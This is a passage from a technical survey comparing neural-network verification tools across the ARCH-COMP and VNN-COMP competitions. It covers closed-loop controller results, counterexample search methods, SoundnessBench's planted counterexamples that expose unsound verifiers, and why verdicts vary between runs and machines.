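| TORA, sigmoid | verified, 4.7 | verified, 7.1 | verified, 0.1 | verified, 0.04 |
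| TORA, tanh | verified, 2.4 | verified, 5.9 | verified, 0.1 | verified, 0.04 |
| Single pendulum | verified, 4.1 | verified, 0.6 | verified, 4.1 | falsified, 0.03 |
| Double pendulum, less robust | unknown, 5.6 | verified, 67 | verified, 825 | – |
| Double pendulum, more robust | falsified, 5.6 | falsified, 1.2 | falsified, 0.4 | – |
| Airplane | falsified, 6.8 | falsified, 6.1 | falsified, 1.9 | – |
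| Attitude control | verified, 5.2 | verified, 3.2 | verified, 7.2 | contradictory, 0.9 |
| Quadrotor | verified, 33 | verified, 3,466 | smaller set only, 9.5 | – |
| Navigation, standard | verified, 412 | verified, 135 | unknown | – |
| Navigation, robust | verified, 2.3 | verified, 22 | verified, 7.6 | verified, 33 |
| Spacecraft docking | unknown, 95 | – | smaller set only, 7.5 | – |
| CartPole | smaller set only, 227 | unknown, 6.5 | – | – |

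CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach never gave contradictory verdicts on the same problem. With the full starting sets, and counting VerticalCAS, CROWN-Reach settled 21 of the 23 problems, CORA 20 and JuliaReach 15.

The "smaller set only" entries are the partial proofs from earlier sections. JuliaReach's results table lists "unknown" for the quadrotor and the docking spacecraft, with times of 9.5 and 7.5 seconds. Those times match its successful runs on the smaller starting sets, so they don't show how long the tool spent on the full problems. CROWN-Reach's table lists "unknown" for "Balancing", which is presumably the CartPole benchmark.

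The double pendulum's labels can also be misleading. The "more robust" controller fails, but it has to keep all four state variables between −1.5 and 1.5, a stricter requirement than the range of −1.7 to 2 allowed for the less robust controller. The two results therefore don't show which controller is better.

### Which tool is fastest depends on the problem

CORA proved the quadrotor property about 100 times faster than CROWN-Reach, which had to split the starting set into 1,024 pieces. On the less robust double pendulum, CROWN-Reach needed 225 pieces and 67 seconds, while CORA returned "unknown" after 5.6 seconds. CORA can also split starting sets, as it did for the standard navigation controller. Sasaki and colleagues do not mention trying this on the double pendulum, so a longer run with splitting might have succeeded.

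The navigation benchmark has two controllers for the same robot, one with standard training and one trained on sets of states. CORA was 181 times faster on the set-trained controller than on the standard one, and CROWN-Reach was six times faster. As a result, CROWN-Reach was three times as fast as CORA on the standard controller, but CORA was ten times as fast as CROWN-Reach on the set-trained one. JuliaReach could verify only the set-trained controller. For this robot, the training method mattered more than the choice of tool. CORA's developers also invented the training method, which may be part of the reason CORA benefits so much from it.

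Some differences in time come from the implementation. JuliaReach split the starting set for TORA's ReLU controller into 240 boxes and analysed them one after another in 66 seconds. If the work were divided perfectly among the server's 64 cores, it would take a little over a second, less than CROWN-Reach's 2.9 seconds. CROWN-Reach may also have been at a disadvantage, because it can use a GPU and the server's published specification doesn't list one.

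The times also leave out the work of finding good settings. CORA's developers tuned its parameters for every benchmark. JuliaReach's error tolerance ranged from 0.5 for the docking spacecraft to a billionth for the pendulums. An engineer with a new controller would have to search for such settings, and the failed attempts could easily take longer than the final run.

CORA needed 4.7 seconds for TORA with its sigmoid controller, but at most 0.2 seconds for any version of VerticalCAS. Both problems cover ten control steps, and the VerticalCAS networks have more hidden neurons (100 each, compared with 60 for TORA). Most of the gap probably comes from following TORA's differential equation, since the VerticalCAS plant moves in discrete steps according to simple arithmetic. The comparison is rough because the networks' activation functions also differ.

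The tools agree on VerticalCAS too. If the aircraft starts out descending at 19.5 feet per second, it stays safe whether the pilot always picks the middle acceleration or the one that brings the two aircraft closer together. At 22.5 feet per second it stays safe only with the middle acceleration, and at the two faster descents it is unsafe with either. JuliaReach ran only the four versions with the middle acceleration.

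### Why immrax disagrees about the single pendulum

The single pendulum starts at an angle between 1 and 1.175 radians from upright, with an angular velocity between 0 and 0.2, and its angle must fall below 1 radian within half a second. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved that it does, and that it then stays in the permitted range. But immrax found that a pendulum starting from the largest angle and velocity doesn't get below 1 radian in time.

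Both verdicts can be right, because immrax leaves out the sample-and-hold, while the other three tools model a controller that holds each command for 0.05 seconds.

A difference this small can change the verdict for the cart. If its controller also acts every 0.05 seconds, then x' = x − 0.05x = 0.95x, and a cart starting at 1 reaches 0.95^10 ≈ 0.599 after half a second, compared with 0.607 under continuous updates. If the cart must be within 0.6 of the target by then, the controller with held commands passes and the continuous one fails. The held commands push slightly harder because each was computed when the cart was slightly further away. The same thing probably happens with the pendulum.

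Holding a command can also make a system less safe, as it did for the controller u = −5x in the previous section. A tool that assumes continuous updates, as immrax does, could correctly verify that controller even though the real cart would overshoot further every time. An engineer with a digital controller can't rely on a proof from immrax unless a separate argument covers the effect of holding the command. Because of this assumption, immrax's very short times also aren't directly comparable with those of the other tools.

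Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025) had already noted this disagreement in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, when immrax first took part. They named attitude control as a second benchmark where its result differed. The 2026 report contradicts itself on this benchmark, with a falsification in immrax's results table and a proof in the text. The closing discussion favours the table, because it again lists attitude control among the benchmarks where continuous feedback changes the outcome. On the other hand, the text describes a simulated run that breaks the requirement on the single pendulum, but no such run on attitude control. immrax's verdict on attitude control will remain unclear until someone reruns the published code.

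### Network results in 2026

VNN-COMP 2026 had 13 tools and 3,373 instances in its regular track, spread over 24 benchmarks. A tool could earn up to 100 points per benchmark. These are the eight highest scores, from Ladner and colleagues:

| Tool | Score (maximum 2,400) | Instances solved | Start-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344 | 3,164 | 5.6 s |
| vibecheck | 2,279 | 3,108 | 1.7 s |
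| PyRAT | 1,814 | 2,679 | 7.5 s |
| NeuralSAT | 1,726 | 2,637 | 3.2 s |
| NNV | 1,150 | 1,991 | 8.2 s |
| CORA | 1,056 | 1,776 | 1.0 s |
| Bright | 1,001 | 2,048 | 2.9 s |
| n2v | 985 | 1,677 | 4.1 s |

α,β-CROWN also won the extended track, with the maximum of 600 points, ahead of vibecheck with 574 and PyRAT with 478.

The number of instances solved is a poor basis for ranking the tools, because one benchmark, on classifying sentences, supplies 1,080 of the 3,373 instances. Bright solved more instances than NNV but scored lower, mainly because it entered fewer benchmarks.

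Only four of the 24 regular benchmarks involve controlling a physical system: ACAS Xu, LinearizeNN, cersyve and LSNC-ReLU. The next table shows how many instances each tool solved in these four and in two related benchmarks from the extended track. A dash means the tool did not take part or solved nothing.

| Tool | ACAS Xu (186) | LinearizeNN (60) | cersyve (12) | LSNC-ReLU (80) | Nonlinear cruise control (50) | Isomorphic ACAS Xu (50) |
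|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 186 | 60 | 12 | 80 | 50 | 50 |
| vibecheck | 186 | 60 | 12 | 80 | 49 | 38 |
| PyRAT | 186 | 60 | 11 | 8 | 49 | 40 |
| NeuralSAT | 183 | 60 | 12 | – | – | – |
| CORA | 184 | 60 | 11 | – | – | 32 |
| NNV | 177 | 60 | 5 | 9 | 19 | – |
| nnenum | 183 | 60 | 3 | – | – | – |
| n2v | 118 | 54 | 6 | – | 39 | – |

On the four regular benchmarks, α,β-CROWN and vibecheck each score 400 points in total, PyRAT 302, NeuralSAT 298 and CORA 291. NeuralSAT is 670 points ahead of CORA in the full ranking but only about 8 points ahead on controllers. Most of the difference comes from image classifiers and other large networks, which matter little to someone with a small controller.

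The ACAS Xu benchmark no longer distinguishes between the best tools. In 2017, Reluplex needed days for a single property. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, vibecheck and PyRAT proved or disproved all ten properties on every network each property applies to, with a limit of 116 seconds per query. LinearizeNN is now just as easy. LSNC-ReLU is much harder for most tools. PyRAT, for example, solved only a tenth of the LSNC-ReLU queries.

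The isomorphic version of ACAS Xu uses the new VNN-LIB format. Its name and the format's keyword suggest that its queries compare two networks with the same structure but different weights. Only α,β-CROWN solved all 50 queries. On a third version, which tests monotonicity, α,β-CROWN, vibecheck, PyRAT and NNV each found counterexamples to all 50 properties.

On the nonlinear cruise control benchmark, the leading tools gave contradictory verdicts on at least one property. α,β-CROWN gave a verdict on all 50 queries and falsified 16 properties. vibecheck and PyRAT each falsified 17, so each must have falsified at least one property that α,β-CROWN verified. None of the three received a penalty, probably because of a rule on rounding errors. A tool earns full points for a counterexample that misses a violation by at most 0.0001, but such a counterexample doesn't refute another tool's proof. An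 engineer should treat a property this close to its limit as having no safety margin, whichever verdict is right.

### Easy queries, hard queries and start-up time

The times for individual queries show why a single average would be misleading. Here are two true properties from ACAS Xu, one easy and one hard, with start-up time excluded:

| Tool | Easy query | Hard query |
|---|---|---|
| nnenum | 0.13 s | 67 s |
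| α,β-CROWN | 0.26 s | 12.9 s |
| CORA | 0.62 s | not solved |
| PyRAT | 0.97 s | 13.1 s |
| vibecheck | 1.65 s | 18.1 s |
| NeuralSAT | 11.4 s | 43 s |
| NNV | 17.9 s | not solved |

nnenum was the fastest tool on the easy query but took five times as long as α,β-CROWN on the hard one. It ran on a 64-core machine without a GPU, while the other six used a machine with a GPU. The organisers let each team choose between machines of equal cost.

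NeuralSAT took between 11 and 13 seconds for most of its ACAS Xu proofs, regardless of how hard they were for other tools. NNV rarely took less than 17.5 seconds for a proof. This suggests that both tools spend a fixed amount of time on a preliminary stage, such as a search for counterexamples, so their times on easy queries are a poor measure of how quickly they can compute bounds.

Start-up times ranged from 0.9 seconds for nnenum to 10.9 seconds for ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales. A few seconds matter little for one difficult proof, but they add up when an engineer divides the state space into many small cells. The study of the taxiing aircraft used 16,384 cells, and restarting α,β-CROWN for each one would take about 25 hours in total, compared with about four hours for nnenum. Checking many cells in one run avoids most of this start-up time.

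### Why the rankings don't carry over

A network verifier's rank in VNN-COMP doesn't show how well it would work in a closed loop. α,β-CROWN leads that competition, but in the POLAR-Express comparison it only supplied bounds on the controller's commands and proved no closed-loop properties.

CROWN-Reach comes from the same research group as α,β-CROWN, but it is a different program. Its results also depend on Flow*, which is not part of VNN-COMP.

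A tool that enters both competitions may use different methods in each. CORA verifies networks alone using ordinary zonotopes on a GPU, splitting both inputs and neurons, but it uses polynomial zonotopes for closed loops. Its sixth place in VNN-COMP therefore doesn't indicate how well it performs on closed loops. NNV took part in the closed-loop competition until 2025 and relied on CORA for nonlinear plants, so NNV's results there partly reflect CORA's code.

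The problems also differ in size. The closed-loop controllers have at most a thousand neurons, while the largest network in VNN-COMP has 138 million parameters. A method that works well on a network that large may have no advantage on a controller with 60 neurons, where the tool's main task is to keep the reachable set small over many control periods.

Sasaki and colleagues state that the purpose of ARCH-COMP is to show what the tools can do, and that the choice of benchmarks may favour some of them. ARCH-COMP doesn't rank the tools. Teams can leave out problems without losing points, so a missing result may mean that a tool failed, that it doesn't support the problem or that nobody tried it.

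Neither competition covers every tool. Marabou, the best-known satisfiability solver for neural networks, did not enter VNN-COMP 2026, so the results don't compare it with the leading verifiers. POLAR-Express and Verisig 2.0 were absent from ARCH-COMP 2026. An engineer considering one of these tools has to rely on older comparisons, often by the tool's own developers, or run the public benchmarks independently.

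## How do tools search for counterexamples, and what do they miss?

VNN-COMP gives a tool the same number of points for a counterexample as for a proof, but most tools start with a quick search for a counterexample and attempt a proof only if the search fails. Checking a candidate input takes a single run of the network, while a proof may involve thousands of subproblems, so a successful search saves a lot of work. A failed search doesn't prove that the property holds, because the search may have missed a counterexample.

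### Random draws

The simplest search tries random inputs. If a fraction p of all inputs violates the property, the number of draws needed to find a violation has mean 1/p and standard deviation √(1 − p)/p. For the cart's two false claims this gives:

| Claim | p | Mean number of draws | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| \|x'\| ≤ 0.4 | 0.2 | 5 | 4.5 |
| \|x'\| ≤ 0.499 | 0.002 | 500 | 499.5 |

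When p is small, the standard deviation is almost as large as the mean, so the length of a search depends heavily on luck. For the second claim, about one search in 20 succeeds within 26 draws, and about one in 20 takes more than 1,500.

Extra variables make random search much slower. If a failure occurs only when each of six variables is in the worst fifth of its range, the chance of finding it in one random draw is 0.2^6 = 0.000064. The search then takes 15,625 draws on average, compared with 5 when the failure depends on only one variable.

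### Following the slope

A gradient attack uses the network's slope to choose the next input to test. The most common is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at a random input, calculates how a small change in each input value would affect the output, and takes a step towards a violation. If the step leaves the allowed range, PGD clips the input back to the nearest allowed value. It repeats this many times, usually from several starting points.

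Suppose PGD starts at x = 0.3 and is used to increase x'. Only the cart's second neuron is active there, so u = −x and the slope of x' is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Because the slope is positive, PGD increases x. A step of 0.7 or more, clipped to the allowed range, ends at x = 1, where x' = 0.5, which is a counterexample to both false claims. PGD disproves |x'| ≤ 0.499 in this single step, while random sampling needs 500 draws on average.

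The slope can also lead away from a counterexample. Suppose a training flaw adds a narrow spike to the controller, so that the cart ends up beyond 0.6 if it starts between 0.300 and 0.301. The claim |x'| ≤ 0.6 is then false, but the cart behaves as before from every other starting point. From almost all of those points, PGD still moves towards an endpoint, where |x'| is 0.5 and the claim holds. A new random start has a 1 in 2,000 chance of landing in the spike.

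A complete solver would eventually find the spike, because the spike requires extra ReLUs and the solver has to consider the cases where they are active. In a larger network, however, this can take a long time.

Random sampling fails on SAT ReLU, a VNN-COMP benchmark of 100 networks that encode true-or-false puzzles like those in the NP-completeness proof. Fifty of the puzzles have a solution. Each input value can be anything from 0 to 1, but in a solution every value must be exactly 0 or 1, so a random draw from the continuous range has zero probability of finding a solution. Kaulen and colleagues report that in 2025, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, CORA and PyRAT found all 50 solutions, while NNV found 16. The results don't show how many of these came from exhaustive search, since clipping can also put a gradient attack exactly on 0 or 1.

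### Spreading the samples more evenly

Random points leave gaps and form clusters, so even a thousand of them can miss every counterexample to the claim |x'| ≤ 0.499. Dividing [−1, 1] into a thousand equal cells and testing each midpoint is certain to find a counterexample, because the last midpoint is 0.999.

SobolBox, a tool from the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar, extends this idea to several inputs. It tests points from a Sobol sequence, which fills a box more evenly than random draws. It then improves the most extreme results with L-BFGS-B, an optimisation method that follows slopes and keeps the inputs within their limits. SobolBox compares the resulting estimated range for each output with the property. *BoxRL-NNV* (Das, 2025) describes a similar tool that uses Latin hypercube samples, which divide each input's range into equal slices and take one value from each.

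The estimated range is an under-approximation because it is based only on values the tool has computed, so it can miss a violation. For the cart with the spike, SobolBox could easily estimate a range of [−0.5, 0.5] and report that |x'| ≤ 0.6 holds. It returns "unsat" in such cases, although its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound".

### Counterexamples found in 2025

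The next table shows how many counterexamples each tool found in the regular track of VNN-COMP 2025, with separate figures for safeNLP, a sentence-classification benchmark, and for two control benchmarks. The numbers in brackets show how many properties in each of these three benchmarks are false, which is known because α,β-CROWN settled every query in them.

| Tool | Whole track | safeNLP (647) | All other benchmarks | ACAS Xu (47) | cersyve (6) |
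|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,082 | 647 | 435 | 47 | 6 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,055 | 645 | 410 | 47 | 6 |
| PyRAT | 1,018 | 647 | 371 | 46 | 6 |
| CORA | 946 | 644 | 302 | 46 | 5 |
| nnenum | 786 | 636 | 150 | 47 | – |
| NNV | 354 | 176 | 178 | 39 | 3 |
| SobolBox | 317 | 215 | 102 | 43 | 6 |

The counterexample totals mostly reflect safeNLP, which accounts for 60 percent of those found by α,β-CROWN. They also depend on how many of the 16 benchmarks each tool entered, and SobolBox entered only nine.

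SobolBox comes last overall but does well on controllers. It found 43 of the 47 counterexamples for ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, and all six for cersyve, which has two to six. On safeNLP, with 30 inputs, it found only a third of the counterexamples. On a benchmark with two inputs, all seven tools found all 17. An engineer with a small controller can therefore expect a search that uses little compute to find many of its faults, but missing even four is unacceptable in a collision avoidance system like ACAS Xu.

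NNV also begins by testing a fixed number of samples, but it found fewer counterexamples than SobolBox on ACAS Xu, cersyve and safeNLP. SobolBox's second stage, which follows slopes from the best samples, probably accounts for part of the difference.

### SobolBox's wrong answers

On safeNLP, SobolBox declared about 800 properties true, but about half of them are false. Its samples had missed the violations.

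The competition's first scoring missed most of these errors. SobolBox received 795 correct proofs and 21 errors on safeNLP. A counterexample from another tool counted against SobolBox only if it violated the property exactly when the organisers replayed it, and some counterexamples fail this check on different hardware. A second scoring allowed a tolerance of one millionth, which raised SobolBox's errors on safeNLP to 403 and its errors across the whole track from 55 to 437.

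Another 33 of the errors come from SAT ReLU and probably have a different cause. Kaulen and colleagues' count combines wrong verdicts with missing counterexamples, and SobolBox did not correctly prove any of the 50 puzzles without a solution. This suggests that SobolBox reported solutions it could not demonstrate. A solution requires one output to be at least 1 and the other to be at most 0 for the same input. SobolBox estimates each output's range separately, so both conditions can look possible even if no single input meets both.

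Sampling can be useful in a verifier if the result comes with a stated level of certainty. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari) uses samples to tighten the bounds inside a network and gives a probabilistic guarantee of soundness. An engineer can decide whether the stated probability is high enough, which a plain "unsat" doesn't allow.

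### Violations that may not exist

Over-approximation causes the opposite problem. PyRAT's type of zonotope gave the cart's next position as

x' = 0.5ε_0 + 0.125ε_1 − 0.125ε_2,

where ε_0 is the starting position and the other two symbols cover the approximation of the ReLUs. The largest value, 0.75, occurs at ε_0 = 1, ε_1 = 1 and ε_2 = −1. This looks like a violation of |x'| ≤ 0.6 from the starting state x = 1. But a cart that starts there ends up at 0.5, so the violation is spurious. It comes from values of ε_1 and ε_2 that the real network never produces at x = 1.

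The same candidate is a real counterexample to |x'| ≤ 0.4. An over-approximation can thus produce a promising candidate, and running the network on it once shows whether the violation is real.

When a differential equation describes the closed loop, even a violation found in simulation can be the result of numerical error. Suppose a cart with continuous feedback, ẋ = −x, starts at 1 and must stay at least 0.6 from its target at 0 for half a second. A crude simulator that takes two steps of 0.25 seconds, with a constant speed in each, gets 0.75 and then 0.5625, which breaks the requirement. The true final position is about 0.607, which meets it. A validated method would return an interval guaranteed to contain the true position, such as [0.606, 0.608], and so rule out this violation. To confirm a violation, the tool has to show that the whole interval, not just part of it, is outside the safe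 set at some moment.

CORA applies this check to any random run that breaks the specification. JuliaReach instead chooses one starting state and computes a validated reachable set around the run from there. Sasaki and colleagues report that, for the airplane and the failing double pendulum, JuliaReach started from the highest value of every uncertain variable. The airplane broke its specification within seven control periods and the pendulum within 18. The set around a single run stays small, so JuliaReach disproved the pendulum's property in 0.4 seconds. Its proof for the other double pendulum controller used 72 separate boxes and took almost 14 minutes.

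CROWN-Reach uses ordinary simulation to find violations. This is reliable for VerticalCAS, whose plant moves in discrete steps. CORA and JuliaReach independently confirmed CROWN-Reach's other two falsifications. An engineer who uses only CROWN-Reach should recheck any violation that exceeds the limit only slightly.

### Using reachability to guide the search

Some failures occur only after a long sequence of control decisions, which random simulation rarely produces. *RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025) uses reachability analysis to decide which sequences are worth simulating. The controllers in the study are ordinary programs, and neural networks represent the plant and the safety requirement.

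One of these programs controls a water tank and has four branches. Over ten control periods, it could follow about a million sequences of branches. RampoNN gives each run a score that measures how far the run stays from a violation. If the water level must not exceed 8, the score is the smallest value of 8 minus the level during the run, and a negative score means a violation. RampoNN groups the sequences and computes bounds on the score for each group. If the lower bound is positive, it discards the group. It passes the remaining sequences to S-TaLiRo, an existing tool that simulates runs and searches for ones with lower scores.

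RampoNN reduced the time needed to find failures by up to 98 percent. In the second case study, a car engine, it found the failures that took the longest sequences to develop. S-TaLiRo, when used by itself, did not find them within the three-hour limit.

The bounds must be tight for this to work. Tsujio and colleagues found that ReLU networks and α-CROWN gave bounds so loose that they ruled out almost nothing. RampoNN uses networks with polynomial activation functions instead. For the largest engine model, the computed set had about 20 times the volume that sampling found, while a ReLU network with the same layers gave a set with about 18,700 times that volume. The paper gives the excess volume as 19 percent in its text, but the figures in its table imply 1,900 percent.

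Tsujio and colleagues also used RampoNN to repair an engine controller. RampoNN found a failure in the first version within 40 seconds. They added a safety mode, and RampoNN found a new failure in the switch to that mode after about a minute. A search of the third version took 17 minutes and found nothing. That result does not prove the third version safe, because S-TaLiRo searches at random and can miss violations in the sequences that the bounds did not rule out.

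Applying the method to a neural controller would take further work. The closest equivalent to a program's branches is the on-off pattern of the controller's ReLUs, and even the gliding drone's 11 ReLUs can form up to 2,048 patterns in each control period.

### Hiding counterexamples to test the verifiers

If one verifier reports a proof and no other tool finds a counterexample, comparing their answers can't show whether the proof is correct. In VNN-COMP 2023, Marabou reported a proof for every query in a benchmark on vision transformers, a type of image classifier, and no other tool could refute any of them. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

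SoundnessBench tests verifiers on properties that its creators know to be false. Zhou and colleagues planted each counterexample in four steps:

1. Choose a random input and a box around it, in which each value may change by up to ε.
2. Choose a counterexample near a corner of the box, with every value changed by at least 98 percent of ε.
3. Train a network to misclassify this point but classify the rest of the box correctly.
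4. Attack the trained network, and discard the case if an attack finds a counterexample.

The training combines two penalties. The first disappears once the wrong class leads by 0.01 at the planted point, because a larger lead would make the point easier to find. The second comes from adversarial training, which tries to remove other misclassified points that PGD finds in the box. Removing one of these points often brought back an earlier one, so the training also reused points from up to 300 previous rounds. When it used only the newest points, no hidden counterexamples survived.

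For the final check, Zhou and colleagues ran PGD from 1,000 starting points with 5,000 steps each, as well as AutoAttack, which combines several attacks. Across 26 networks, these methods missed 206 of the 260 planted counterexamples.

These counterexamples occupy tiny regions. In one network with 25 inputs, each of which may change by up to 0.5, the average distance from a planted counterexample to the nearest correctly classified point was 0.00026. If the misclassified region were a cube extending that far in each direction, a random draw would land in it with a probability of about 10^−82.

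Three verifiers reported proofs for some of these false properties:

| Verifier | Networks | Hidden counterexamples | Wrong proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | two with average pooling | 10 | 10 when splitting neurons, 7 when splitting inputs |
| NeuralSAT | two with average pooling | 10 | 10 when splitting neurons, 4 when splitting inputs |
| Marabou (2023 version) | one with tanh | 10 | 10 |
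| Marabou (2023 version) | two vision transformers | 20 | 19 |

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on the same networks because both use the auto_LiRPA library. An average pooling layer replaces patches of an image with their averages. The library assumed that the distance between patches always equals their width, and it gave wrong bounds without a warning when it didn't. The developers of auto_LiRPA have fixed the bug, and both verifiers now use the corrected version. An engineer who had run both tools as a cross-check would have seen them agree on a wrong answer.

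The cause of Marabou's errors is still unknown, but its developers suspect the interaction with Gurobi, a commercial optimiser. The tanh error is more worrying for control engineers than the average pooling error, because many controllers use tanh, while average pooling is used mainly for images.

PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou reported no wrong proofs, but they proved nothing on the networks with average pooling or tanh, and neither supports the vision transformers. The absence of wrong proofs on these networks is therefore little evidence that they are sound.

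SoundnessBench can also miss serious bugs. Zhou and colleagues deliberately made α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT unsound by shrinking the input box and the bounds inside the network. They had to shrink them by 26 to 50 percent, depending on the network, before either tool reported a wrong proof. Shrinking the box by 3 percent already excludes the planted counterexamples, but the tools' bounds were still too loose to complete a proof. In a second test, they made the tools skip subproblems at random, and the benchmark exposed the bug only when the tools skipped about 40 percent or more.

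VNN-COMP 2025 included a version of SoundnessBench with 50 queries, all about false properties. The α,β-CROWN team had proposed the benchmark, and their tool found counterexamples for all 50 queries. NeuralSAT found counterexamples for 30 and wrongly reported 12 properties as proved, while CORA found none and wrongly reported 18 as proved. The first scoring counted the two tools' 30 wrong proofs as correct because the organisers judged verdicts by replaying the tools' counterexamples and did not use the known answers. The second scoring penalised all 30 wrong proofs. Kaulen and colleagues plan to explore using known answers in future competitions.

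## Why do results change between runs and between machines?

A verifier can return different verdicts when run twice on the same network and property. If the verifier is sound, usually one run returns a definite answer and the other returns "unknown", because only one finds a proof or counterexample in time. Rounding differences can also make the same input violate the property on one machine and satisfy it on another.

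### How a time limit changes the verdict

In VNN-COMP 2025, Kaulen and colleagues gave each ACAS Xu query 116 seconds, so that all 186 would fit into six hours. Suppose a tool takes 100 seconds on average to solve some query, and its solving time follows an exponential distribution. This means that its chance of finishing in the next second is always the same, however long it has been running. A search that keeps trying new random starting points behaves roughly like this. The chance of finishing within the limit is

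1 − e^(−116/100) ≈ 0.69.

The tool therefore settles the query in about 69 percent of runs and returns "unknown" in the rest. Two runs of the same tool on the same network and property give different verdicts about 43 percent of the time.

Solving times often vary less than this. The last column of the table assumes a bell curve with a standard deviation of 24 percent of the mean, the spread one study of SMT solvers measured on a set of hard queries.

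| Mean solving time | Solved within 116 s (exponential) | Solved within 116 s (24 percent spread) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 100% | 100% |
| 50 s | 90% | 100% |
| 100 s | 69% | 75% |
| 200 s | 44% | 4% |
| 1,000 s | 11% | 0% |

With the smaller spread, verdicts change from run to run only for queries whose mean time is close to the limit, but under the exponential distribution even a query that takes 1,000 seconds on average is occasionally solved within the limit.

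The same effect makes benchmark totals vary. If a benchmark contains ten queries whose solving times are exponentially distributed with a mean of 100 seconds, the tool solves 6.9 of them on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.5. One run might solve six and the next eight, and a reader who saw only those totals could easily conclude that the tool had improved.

### Random starts in the search for counterexamples

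The random starting point of a gradient attack such as PGD can determine whether it reaches a counterexample. Zhou and colleagues measured this effect while testing SoundnessBench, their set of networks with hidden counterexamples. They ran α,β-CROWN, the only verifier in their study with an explicit seed setting, using five seeds on two networks with average pooling.

| Network and type of property | Splitting neurons | Splitting inputs | Changed with the seed? |
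|---|---|---|---|
| First network, properties known to be false | 100% "verified" | 75% "verified", 25% timeout | no |
| First network, ordinary properties | 100% verified | 100% verified | no |
| Second network, properties known to be false | 55.6–66.7% falsified | 55.6–66.7% falsified | yes |
| Second network, ordinary properties | 100% timeout | 100% timeout | no |

Only the share of falsified properties changed. The two percentages correspond to five and six out of nine, so the difference is probably a single counterexample. Zhou and colleagues attribute the change to PGD's random starting points.

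The average pooling bug caused the "verified" results for false properties, and α,β-CROWN repeated them with every seed. Repeating a run therefore doesn't test soundness, because a programming error can produce the same wrong answer every time.

This experiment is too small to show that seeds rarely matter, since it covers only one tool and two networks. It also reports verdicts but not solving times. A query that always times out, or always finishes well within the limit, would keep the same verdict even if its solving time varied a lot. Which networks the experiment used is also unclear. The appendix gives their sizes, but the paper's main results list at most one hidden counterexample for networks of those sizes, so the appendix's labels are probably wrong.

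### The order in which a solver tries its cases

A solver's running time can depend heavily on which neurons it splits first. Suppose a query has 11 undecided ReLUs, as many as the gliding drone's network, and the property depends on only one of them. The solver has two cases to check if it splits that neuron first, but 2^11 = 2,048 if it splits it last. Solvers use estimates to choose the next neuron, and when two estimates are nearly equal, the choice can depend on the random seed, the order of the lines in the input file, or a rounding error.

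The order matters in a different way when the property is false. If all the counterexamples lie in one half of the search space, a solver that starts with the other half must finish searching it before finding any. The running time is therefore either very short or very long, depending on which half the solver searches first.

The most detailed measurements are of SMT solvers used to verify ordinary programs. *Mariposa* (Zhou, 2023) generated more than three million queries from existing ones by renaming symbols, reordering assertions (the conditions in a query) and changing the solver's seed, all of which preserve a query's meaning. Running them took about 578 days of processor time.

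A query is unstable if the solver succeeds on some of its variants and fails on others. *Mariposa* reports that 2.6 percent of 17,043 queries from six projects, or about 440, were unstable with the latest solver version. Even a rate this low can still be a problem for a project with thousands of queries, because every one of them must succeed.

*Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification* (2026) measured the effect of changing only the order of the assertions. On hard queries from the SMT solver competition, the solver cvc5's solving times had a standard deviation of 24 percent of the mean, which is the spread used in the table above, and 12 percent of the queries were unstable.

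These percentages don't apply directly to neural networks. Many program verification queries contain quantified formulas, which state that something holds "for every" value of a variable. In a follow-up study, Zhou found that a single quantified formula caused the problem in 61 percent of the unstable queries examined. The queries Marabou accepts have no such formulas.

Bounded model checking is a closer comparison because it unrolls a program for a fixed number of steps, much as a user can unroll a control loop. *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification* found that more than 10 percent of the hard bounded model checking queries were unstable for the solver Z3. So shuffling can matter for unrolled problems too, although programs and neural networks lead to very different formulas.

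Evidence from network verifiers is indirect. Wang and colleagues nearly halved β-CROWN's average time on an image classifier by changing the rule that picks the next neuron to split. The random choices in Marabou's default search could affect its running time similarly.

### Parallel work and busy machines

A fixed seed doesn't always make a parallel program repeatable. If 64 subproblems are queued for eight processors and one subproblem contains a counterexample, the running time depends on when that subproblem is processed, which depends partly on how the operating system schedules processes. The effect can be larger in tools such as NeuralSAT that learn rules during the search, because a rule learned early saves work in many later branches.

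Graphics processors are another source of variation because they may sum the same numbers in a different order each time, which makes the results differ in their last digits. This difference rarely matters by itself, but it can change which of two neurons with nearly equal scores the verifier splits next, and the rest of the search depends on that choice.

Other programs running on the same machine slow a verifier down without changing its search, but the slowdown can change the verdict by pushing the run past its time limit. In VNN-COMP 2026, nnenum proved a hard ACAS Xu property in 67 seconds, with a limit of 116 seconds. At half the speed, it would have timed out. α,β-CROWN needed 12.9 seconds for the same property, so it would have finished even at an eighth of the speed.

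The closed-loop competition roughly shows how much running times vary on a well-controlled machine. Sasaki and colleagues used the same 12 benchmarks and hardware in 2026 as in 2025, and distributed the tools in containers, which package a program with the libraries it needs. They describe the times of CORA, CROWN-Reach and immrax as broadly comparable in both years. The report gives only one time per problem, so the effects of machine load, scheduling and small code changes can't be separated.

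### New versions of the software

JuliaReach was the exception in that comparison. After its developers rewrote its Taylor model libraries, several proofs became two to four times as fast:

| Problem | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Double pendulum, less robust | 40 min | 14 min |
| TORA, ReLU | 232 s | 66 s |
| Unicycle-like car | 16 s | 7 s |
| Single pendulum | 11 s | 4 s |

The method and the verdicts stayed essentially the same. Part of the speedup only reversed a considerable slowdown that updates to the Julia compiler had caused in the old code. With a half-hour limit, the double pendulum would have gone from "unknown" to "verified" from the speedup alone.

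Solver and verifier updates don't always help. *Mariposa* reports that newer solver versions often made projects less stable. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tested versions of ESBMC, a verifier for ordinary programs, going back to 2018, and found that its performance on neural network code went up and down over the years.

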